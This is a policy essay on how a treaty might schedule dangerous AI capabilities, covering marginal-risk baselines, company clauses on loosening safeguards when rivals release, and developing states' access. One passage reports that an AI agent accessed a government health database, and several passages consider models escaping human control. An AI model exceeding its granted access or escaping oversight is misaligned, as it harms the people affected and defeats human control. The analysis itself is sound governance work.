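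Even the 1% is a guess, because nobody yet knows what the system does and outside scientists haven't formally reviewed the results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If several systems can do a similar job, finding one of them sooner is worth less.

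The case does offer an unusual clue about which capability was responsible. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report from Anthropic, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues link the discovery to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. But the agents also had to write code, search databases and work for hours with little supervision. A treaty that restricted those general skills could have prevented the discovery even if it didn't mention biology.

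Some scientific skills are easier to test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the proteins designed in a campaign with two of its models were successful across 15 targets, with rates for individual targets ranging from zero to 90%. Anthropic chose mostly well-studied targets, so other scientists can compare these rates with published ones. That makes the capability's effect in the laboratory fairly clear, although the figures come from the company that sells the models. The test can't show how many of these proteins will ever help a patient.

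### Is hazard any easier to measure?

The evidence on AI's risks in biology includes a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 of them could use the best available AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. Participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code.

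Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69% against 55%, but this difference was not quite statistically significant either.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a reduction) to 2.62 times.

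That upper figure helps rule out the most dramatic claims about novices who used mid-2025 models. It doesn't cover trained biologists, newer models or software built to guide a user through each step. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The study also provided a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Cyberattacks are easier to test because the whole attack takes place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having them attack simulated networks. In a hypothetical example, a model takes over a test network in six of 20 attempts, while last year's model managed it once. Such a test measures one capability directly, at modest cost and without hurting anyone, and testers can repeat it whenever a new model appears.

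Like other benchmark tests, though, a simulated attack can't show how likely a real one is or how much damage it would do. A model that fails the test may still be dangerous, because an attacker might give it better tools or more time. The biology trial, like any test of flaw-finding, can't separate harmful uses from good ones, because a person who learns to grow cells with AI's help could become a terrorist or a cancer researcher.

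### Which side has the better evidence?

Researchers have studied how AI affects ordinary programming by running several controlled experiments and following thousands of developers at work. Their estimates disagree, but most show that people write more code with AI. Researchers have much less evidence about how far ordinary coding help increases serious harm.

Tests can establish how well a model finds software flaws far more reliably than anyone can estimate what that ability is worth. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic reported finding with its Mythos Preview model show that the capability is useful to defenders. To estimate the yearly benefit, a committee would need to know how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited, and how much damage they would have done. Estimating the expected harm from the capability would require much the same guesses about attackers. The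 committee can therefore measure hazard more reliably than benefit only if it defines hazard as what the model can do, rather than the losses it is likely to cause.

For biology, the evidence on both sides is limited. The trial had a stronger design than the studies of Anthropic's discoveries because it compared randomly assigned groups. But it tested models that are now more than a year old, and it was too small to detect a moderate effect. The enzyme system might become an important medical tool or might never be useful.

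These differences favour a hazard-only rule for capabilities that testers can isolate, because the committee would need a test result rather than a valuation. But the unmeasured benefits may still be large. If the committee entered zero for every benefit it couldn't price, it would assign no value to a future cancer drug.

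## Does it help to ask only about marginal risk?

A committee that can't price benefits reliably may still want a way to keep less important items off its schedule. One candidate is marginal risk, which a committee would calculate like this:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk in the baseline

Suppose that criminals who attack hospital computers succeed in 10% of their attempts with the tools they already have, and in 13% once they can use a new AI model. The model's marginal risk is then three percentage points. Its hazard, which here is its ability to break into a hospital's computers, is the same however many other ways in there are. Marginal risk also differs from net benefit, because it subtracts only the danger that existed anyway and leaves out economic gains, such as the money that the model saves for banks. If defenders use the model to repair flaws and attacks then succeed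 less often, the marginal risk falls and could even be negative.

A treaty could therefore adopt a marginal-risk test without settling whether economic benefits count. If they do count, they have to be measured against the same baseline as the harm, but a state could easily ignore this in a negotiation. It might argue that listing the flaw-finding capability would make nobody safer, because attackers can get it elsewhere, and also that listing it would cost the economy $20 billion a year. But if attackers can get it elsewhere, so can most banks, and they would lose much less than $20 billion.

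### The 2024 debate about open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a marginal-risk framework designed for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer watching.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, then works out how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that releasing the weights adds risk, and asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. For flaw-finding, the threat might be a gang that extorts money from hospitals. The assessor would need to know how often such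 gangs already succeed, how quickly hospitals install software fixes, and how much more often the gangs would succeed with the model.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research at the time couldn't answer these questions well for threats like cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions.

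In July 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, applied the same idea in a report on open weights. It defined marginal risks as those unique to powerful open models, compared with existing technologies, including closed models. The agency recommended against restricting the weights but conceded that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). Both studies are more than two years older than today's models, so their method is more useful now than their findings about the evidence.

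Closed models were a sensible baseline for the NTIA because it had to decide only whether to restrict open models, and closed models would exist whatever it decided. A treaty that listed a capability could restrict it in both open and closed models, so its members can't assume that closed models will have it.

### How risk creeps up

The choice of baseline can determine whether a committee ever lists anything. To continue the invented case, suppose a listing requires the attackers' success rate to rise by at least five points, and each new model adds three.

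| Model | Attacks that succeed | Rise since the previous model | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – |
| First | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |

If the committee compares each model with its predecessor, it lists none of them, even though attacks succeed more than twice as often after the fourth model as they did originally. It would list the second model if it compared each one with the original success rate of 10%.

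AI developers already have to choose a baseline for marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. If they move towards post-AI baselines, every model may look safe by itself while the total danger becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats this warning and adds that some developers compare a model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's.

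A fixed baseline has problems too. If models go on improving, every new one will eventually exceed the threshold, and the schedule will again include almost everything. The comparison also becomes harder each year, because testers need people who work without AI, and AI is now part of ordinary search engines and office programs. Members could deal with both problems by moving the baseline occasionally, as long as they did so by an open vote and published the total rise since the original date. This would avoid the danger of a baseline that moves automatically whenever somebody releases a model.

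### Three baselines for the same model

A treaty could also use a baseline that no company would choose, which is the world as it would be if the treaty worked. Suppose that members would all obey a listing, but that some attackers would still get weaker models elsewhere and succeed 12% of the time. The fourth model then has three different marginal risks:

| Baseline | Attacks that succeed in the baseline | Marginal risk of the fourth model |
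|---|---|---|
| Tools without AI | 10% | 12 points |
| Models already released | 19% | 3 points |
| A world in which the treaty works | 12% | 10 points |

Researchers have had the most practice with the first baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice, then estimates how the models change that risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for scenarios ranging from phishing to espionage. The biology trial with 153 novices made a similar comparison by giving one group only the internet. The method works better for crimes that people already commit than for loss of control, where an AI system escapes its developer's direction, because there is no earlier record of such events to use as a baseline.

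Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The lowest tier for cyberattacks includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources" but gives no date, so the standard could rise as public tools improve. A model reaches the highest cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, regardless of what other tools can do. Treaty drafters could word an entry for flaw-finding in the same way, and the committee would then not need to compare a model with existing tools.

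The second baseline, models already released, is the easiest to observe. Members need it to estimate how many attacks they would prevent next month by withholding one more model, since attackers already have the released ones. But it is a bad basis for the listing criterion because of creep.

The third baseline fits the decision that members face because it compares a world with the listing to a world without it. But the committee would have to predict which states will comply and how many attackers will find a substitute, and a state that opposed the listing could always predict that few states would comply. The baseline is therefore better suited to choosing a control measure than to deciding whether something is dangerous enough to list.

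### "Others will release it anyway"

The argument that others will release the same capability anyway can be sound for one company acting alone. Suppose three rivals already sell flaw-finding models without safeguards. A fourth company that adds strict safeguards will lose customers, and most attackers will use one of the other three models. Safeguards can also be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it needs.

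The same argument mostly fails at a treaty conference, because a treaty is meant to change what the others do. A fishing boat's owner may be right that somebody else will catch any fish he leaves in the sea, but that is the reason for having a catch limit that applies to every boat.

A committee that assessed developers one at a time could greatly underestimate the value of a listing. The discussion under the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* includes a case with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. If all three carry on, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one stops, the chance is still 96%, so each developer can truthfully claim that its own work adds only 3.2 percentage points. If all three stop, the chance falls to zero. The three individual reductions add up to 9.6 points, about a tenth of the 99.2 points the developers could remove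 by agreeing to stop.

The post also makes a moral objection: a laboratory that runs a 1% risk each month of starting a pandemic isn't excused because other laboratories are careless too. One commenter replies that people who build AI believe their own contribution improves the odds of a good future, which is different from claiming that it adds little risk. Treaty members don't need to settle this, because even someone who excuses a single company can accept that a rule for all companies would prevent more harm than restraint by one.

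Courts have faced a similar problem. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable.

### States outside the treaty and models already in circulation

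The argument still holds wherever a treaty has no effect. Suppose a listing would reduce attackers' success rate from 22% to 12%, but a state outside the treaty hosts a model as capable as the listed ones. If half of the attackers switch to that model, the average success rate will be 17%, so the listing will reduce it by five percentage points instead of ten. If all of the attackers switch, the listing won't reduce it at all.

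Complete switching is less likely than it sounds. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that one company could drop its safeguards without increasing misuse only if attackers knew about the other dangerous model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both together. The researchers doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, since one model may be good at something the other does badly. A gang might use one to find software flaws and the other to write convincing emails to hospital staff.

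Other kinds of harm don't depend on attackers switching. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault will harm additional patients. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. For these risks, a listing that covers only some of the world's models still protects people.

Members can't recall copies of models whose weights are already public, so a listing can only restrict later models. The listing's value then depends partly on how long open models take to match closed ones. The NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government track this delay, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

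Suppose that members begin to consider a capability when a closed model first shows it, and take 13 months to list it, as long as the first change to the chemical weapons schedules took. If open models are nine months behind closed ones, anybody can download the capability four months before the listing. If they are 18 months behind, the listing comes five months before the open models, and members can still stop their developers from releasing them. The nine- and 18-month delays are invented, but the comparison suggests that members should start the listing procedure at a lower level of capability than the one they most want to control. Even a listing that came only a few months ahead of the open models could be worth having if software makers used the time to repair flaws.

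*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the precautions for an open model on how capable it is compared with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would need outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those well below would need only simplified tests and self-governance. This is a reasonable way to assign scarce testers, but it would be a risky way to decide which capabilities a treaty lists. If closed models improved quickly, an open model could fall into the lowest category without becoming any less able to break into a hospital's computer network. The framework itself cautions that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm the model could cause later.

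### Company rules on rivals' releases

Several AI companies include the argument about rivals in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found some form of it in at least six of the 13 policies that companies and research organisations had published by October 2025.

OpenAI's clause is among the most detailed. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

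In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company still used the framework on 1 September to assign its Astra model to the highest cyber level. No finished revision was known by early December.

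Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The May 2025 version was much broader. If a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because it would add little to the risk. It would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, so the clause shows how a company justified the practice, not what its current rule is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records more changes by August, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

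The other four clauses, as they stood in October 2025, vary in how directly they refer to competitors:

| Company | What the policy allows or compares |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security, or if the benefits of open release outweigh the risks |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
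| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | Asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Applied literally, Meta's definition has the odd consequence that if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could occur with the other one. Google DeepMind's clause combines a condition about marginal risk with one about benefits, which a treaty should keep separate.

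*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that Microsoft's comparison makes the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so the comparison can't lower the standard.

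The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, is less clear. According to Williams and colleagues, its sixth commitment, on protecting models from theft, appears to allow a company to compare its model with open ones. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if a similar one is free to download. Williams and colleagues are unsure whether a company may make the same comparison when choosing safeguards against harmful behaviour or misuse.

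All these clauses require a company to judge its competitors' models, often without seeing the evidence. The company may overestimate what a competitor's model can do, or miss safeguards that the competitor keeps secret, and either mistake would make it easier to justify weaker safeguards of its own. A treaty's technical body could judge the models more accurately if members gave it access to them.

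Some company leaders now make the fishing-boat argument for common rules. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would let companies keep developing models without penalizing the more careful ones, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals.

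Their proposal doesn't yet solve the problem of comparison. They suggest basing the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code.

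## What would a listing do to developing states' access to AI?

Most of the states that would vote on an AI schedule have no company that trains advanced models. Their banks, clinics and programmers use models from abroad, mainly from the United States and China. A listing would therefore affect them largely through how foreign governments and companies responded to it, which their delegates would find hard to predict.

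### How access could shrink

Exporting states could limit sales of the hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement under which a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for AI. He intends access to the chips as a reward for taking part. But a country needs these chips both to train large models and to run them for many users, so a government that couldn't afford inspectors might be left with older hardware even for harmless services. It would also have few other sellers. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control.

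Licences could unintentionally have a similar effect. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company must spend $500,000 a year on a licence in each country where it offers a listed model. It could easily afford this in a country where it earns $200 million, but it would lose money in one where it earns $400,000, and would probably leave. Members could avoid much of this by recognising one another's licences, so that a company paid for one inspection instead of one in every country.

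Companies sometimes withdraw even from large markets. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a model that handled images as well as text in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company would give up far less by leaving Malawi than by leaving the EU, which has about 450 million people, many of them well off.

The loss of open models might matter most in the long run, because local developers build on them. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan organisation that works on maternal care, made a Swahili model from Meta's Llama. The Indian company Sarvam built one of its models on an open model from Mistral, a French company. If members banned the release of weights for any model that could find and exploit software flaws, both organisations could keep their existing copies but would have no better model to build on later. Few local developers could train a replacement. Belfield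 expected in 2024 that the largest training runs would soon cost billions of dollars.

A state could lose a Swahili health service because of a listing aimed at hacking, if the service runs on a model that can also break into computers.

### Poorer states also bear the harm

Developing states have strong reasons to want some capabilities controlled. In 2022 criminals attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, and the country declared a national emergency. Later that year a cyberattack took the government of Vanuatu, a Pacific state, offline for weeks. Both attacks show how badly a small state can suffer when it has few specialists to rebuild its systems, though neither is evidence about today's AI.

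AI may widen this difference in defences. A Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack was now under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Microsoft sells security products, so outsiders should want to see the data. If he is right, the speed at which a hospital installs repairs matters a great deal. The figures in this table are invented:

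| Hospital | Days to install a repair | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days to write | Days exposed if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Poorly funded | 60 | 30 | 59 |

Faster attacks add four days of exposure at the well-funded hospital and 29 at the poorly funded one. Defenders elsewhere may use the same AI to find the flaw and publish a repair, but the poorly funded hospital isn't protected until somebody installs it. But an AI that installed repairs automatically could help a hospital with no security staff more than a rich one. Whether a listing helps such a hospital depends on whether it keeps that service available while making attacks rarer.

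AI systems can harm states that had no part in building them. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A government with fewer people monitoring its networks might not have found out.

### What governments say

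Developing states' governments talk more about access than about listing criteria, understandably, since nobody has proposed a schedule. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned in September 2026 that AI must not create new divides. Outlook India reports that he urged countries of the Global South to raise their concerns together so that these "do not get deprioritised", and to share AI tools they had developed themselves. In a debate on the UN's scientific panel on AI, China asked the panel to treat helping countries build their own capacity as a core issue, and Iran said that developing countries must be heard, according to a United Nations summary.

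Some of these governments have suspected that safety is a pretext. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, told Goldberg that some developing countries asked, in her words, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They feared a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Dwan thinks governments have since moved closer together on the need to manage AI's risks, though only very recently.

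The Finnish-Norwegian Call for Control, as published by the President of Finland, asks governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed it at the launch, so at least some African governments don't regard oversight as a pretext for excluding them. India was not among the first signatories.

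But the statement's practical promise is narrower than its wording on benefits. It calls for countries in all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", which the Hindustan Times describes as a way to stop the gap from widening. A Kenyan laboratory that could test models would help Kenya judge a proposed listing, but it wouldn't help a Kenyan clinic whose supplier had left the country.

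### The committee vote of November 2026

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* and other Russian reports give 42, but the UN's own count is more reliable.

Russia's draft UN resolution on AI has 13 points and is about supporting the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and that Brazil, India and China voted for it. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) says the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations,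 calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses. Sputnik is Russian state media and had reason to emphasise those parts.

According to EconoTimes, the objectors mostly gave other reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

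Developing countries did not all take the same view either. Cuba said they needed a real role in making AI and in writing the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. That complaint also matters for a treaty, because a state that can't afford to send experts to a listing committee may not learn what it would lose from a listing until after the vote.

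The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many states want wider access. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on closing the gap in access to AI, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reported. States seem more likely to have changed their minds about the sponsor and the forum than about access. The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December 2026, and no result was known early that month.

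The 79 supporters cast 58% of the yes and no votes. Under a two-thirds rule, that share is too small to list a capability but more than enough to block a listing. These states might not vote together on a real proposal, but they would have a reason to if the listing threatened their access to AI.

### Ketamine: keeping a useful drug off the list

Governments have faced this problem with medicines. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that some people take for its hallucinatory effects, and heavy use can badly damage the bladder. But it is unusually well suited to hospitals with little equipment. Patients usually keep breathing unaided, so surgeons can operate without an anaesthetic machine or a reliable supply of oxygen and electricity. Ketamine has been on WHO's list of essential medicines since 1985.

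WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, which assesses drugs for the 1971 treaty, reviewed ketamine in 2006 and found too little evidence to justify listing it. In 2012 the committee concluded that international control was not appropriate. China, which had a serious problem with ketamine abuse, then proposed putting the drug in Schedule I, which bans almost all medical use. The committee again advised against control in its 2014 report. It warned that listing ketamine would make it harder to obtain, which would limit emergency surgery and cause a public-health crisis in countries without an affordable alternative.

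By the time the Commission on Narcotic Drugs met in March 2015, China had reduced its request to listing ketamine in Schedule IV, the least strict schedule. The Commission postponed the decision and asked WHO for more information. WHO's expert committee reviewed the drug again in November 2015 and repeated its advice. A decade later, the Commission's members still hadn't listed it.

WHO opposed even a Schedule IV listing, which allows medical use, because it was concerned about what happens in practice. Phenobarbital, a cheap epilepsy medicine, is in Schedule IV, and many patients in poor countries can't get it. Hospitals there also run short of morphine, which the 1961 narcotics treaty permits for pain relief. International control is only one cause of these shortages, alongside others such as a lack of money and doctors' fear of addiction. But permits and records require staff that a poor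 health ministry may not have, and a cautious official can refuse an import.

The committee also judged that ketamine abuse wasn't a large enough danger to public health worldwide to justify listing the drug. Abuse was concentrated in parts of Asia, while the hospitals that most needed ketamine were often in Africa. The committee could therefore suggest that badly affected countries control ketamine at home, as long as surgeons could still get it.

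That solution would work poorly for AI that finds and exploits software flaws, because licensing a hacking model at home doesn't stop attackers from using it abroad. The ketamine case supports leaving a capability off a schedule only if poorer states depend on it, have no affordable substitute and can contain the harm within their borders. Explaining a dosage chart to a nurse in her own language might meet those conditions and breaking into computers probably wouldn't, but one model could do both.

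### DDT: listing a chemical and protecting one use

The Stockholm Convention took the opposite approach to the insecticide DDT. Members listed it from the start in the annex for restricted chemicals but allowed its use against insects that spread disease. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, where a single treatment can kill or repel malaria mosquitoes for months.

South Africa's experience showed the risk of giving up DDT. It stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996 and switched to another class of insecticide, but mosquitoes resistant to it spread. Reported cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, when the country brought DDT back. Cases then fell sharply, though a better malaria drug introduced soon afterwards also contributed. Delegates finished negotiating the Stockholm Convention in Johannesburg in December 2000.

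The treaty's entry for DDT sets several conditions on the protected use. A state must notify the secretariat, which keeps a public register of producers and users. It may use DDT only against disease-carrying insects, must follow WHO's guidance, and must not choose DDT over "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives" that are available to it. Every three years it reports how much it used and why. The conference of the parties consults WHO at least that often on whether DDT is still needed. To reduce that need, members also undertake to promote research on alternatives.

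The word "locally" matters because an insecticide that works in Brazil may fail against resistant mosquitoes in Mozambique, and one that is cheap for a rich country may use up a poor country's spraying budget. An AI treaty could adopt the same test, letting a state keep using a listed model as long as it had no safe, affordable alternative that worked in its languages and on its internet connections.

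Keeping the protected use separate from the dangerous one would be harder for AI than for DDT. Farmers once spread DDT over whole fields, whereas spraying teams use a gram or two on each square metre of wall. Some of the health programmes' DDT may end up on farms, but a ministry that orders enough for every field in the country will attract attention. There would be no such warning if somebody diverted an AI model to attacks.

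Treaty members could get closer to the DDT arrangement by protecting supervised access instead of copies. A health ministry would use the model through a service that kept records and blocked attacks, and the register would name the ministry and its purpose. This would protect patients but leave the ministry dependent on a foreign provider, which developing states say they want to avoid.

DDT is the better model for a capability that poses a serious danger across borders, because members can restrict most uses of the capability without removing it where people depend on it. But if officials in a poor country can't process the permits, the DDT approach could still cause the kind of shortages that WHO feared for ketamine, even though the treaty allows the use.

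### More time and more money

Drafters could also give poorer states longer to comply. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer from gases such as CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It required rich countries to stop using most CFCs by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. A fund paid for by richer members covered developing countries' agreed extra costs. The arrangement worked well overall, but in the 1990s smugglers brought CFCs from countries that could still make them into countries that had banned them.

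A longer deadline would be riskier for AI, because attackers anywhere could rent a listed model online from a state whose deadline hadn't expired. Members could still safely allow extra time for administrative duties, such as reporting and setting up a national regulator, but they would have to be more careful about allowing extra time to host a listed capability.

Money and technical help have fewer drawbacks. The Stockholm Convention obliges richer members to provide both, and recognises that how well developing members carry out their duties will depend on whether that money arrives. An AI treaty's fund could pay for testers, delegates' travel and staff to repair hospital computers. The repairs would be useful even if the listing failed, because they would also protect against attackers who get a model from outside the treaty. But this help wouldn't replace a service that people have lost.

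Guaranteed access would address that loss directly. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would both promote research and shared benefits and check that states comply with safeguards. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister has also compared such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In a hypothetical bargain, states that accepted restrictions on a listed capability would receive a set amount of computing time, at a fixed price, on inspected models that work in their main languages.

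The weak point of such a bargain is who controls the supply. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project. He hopes the project would spread the benefits widely, but most developing states would be outside it and could lose access if they quarrelled with Washington. The guarantee would be more believable if there were two or more independent suppliers, or if each state could run copies of safe models on its own machines.

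### Promises in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

Older treaties have offered access in exchange for restraint. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets only five members have nuclear weapons. Its Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing areas. The IAEA helps poorer states use nuclear techniques in fields such as cancer treatment and pest control.

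Many developing states say that the richer members of the NPT haven't kept their side of the bargain. The IAEA's programme of technical cooperation relies largely on voluntary payments. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, agrees on export limits outside the treaty. Suppliers answer that these limits keep equipment out of weapons programmes, as the treaty also requires. In 2008 the group gave India, which has never joined the NPT, an exemption that opened up civilian nuclear trade. States that had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to that trade could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

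The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise. Under Article XI, members are to carry out the treaty without hampering economic or technological development, and to allow the fullest possible exchange of chemicals and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Iran and other members have long complained about the Australia Group, an informal set of exporting countries that coordinates controls on chemicals and equipment. The group's members reply that the controls affect few sales and help them meet their duty not to assist chemical weapons programmes. In 2011 the treaty's members agreed on a framework for carrying out Article XI, but the dispute continued.

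In both disputes the supplier decides whether a refusal is justified, and the treaty doesn't say how much exchange is enough. An AI treaty could instead state how much computing time members will receive, require a supplier that refuses a request to give reasons within 60 days, and let the technical body review those reasons. Suppliers would resist a clause that forced them to sell, but they might accept one that required them to explain their refusals.

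Article X of the chemical weapons treaty may be more useful for AI. It lets a member ask for help if someone uses or threatens to use chemical weapons against it, and members share equipment and knowledge for protection. For AI that finds software flaws, the equivalent would be early warnings of flaws, tested repairs and a team sent to help a country such as Vanuatu when its government networks go down. Richer states have their own reason to provide this help, because attackers often use poorly protected computers in one country to reach targets in another.

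### Who speaks for poorer states?

Producers can cite poor countries' needs to protect their own sales, as asbestos exporters have done. An AI company might warn that a listing would deprive African schools of AI tutors, even though nearly all its revenue comes from sales to American offices. Governments do something similar. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the November draft as a way of resisting dictation by a handful of states and corporations. But 72news.ru also reports that Russia sees no need for more limits on military AI. The draft left out military uses, which suited that position. A rich state that stresses safety may also be protecting its companies' lead.

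A self-interested argument can still be true, so a committee needs a way to check it. The ketamine argument was persuasive partly because it came from WHO, which doesn't sell the drug, and because ketamine had long been off patent and cheap. The case for DDT relied on malaria programmes that could count their patients. For AI, the committee could ask health ministries and local developers which models they use, what they would use instead, and how long switching would take. It should pay for this work, or it will mostly hear from companies that can afford to send evidence.

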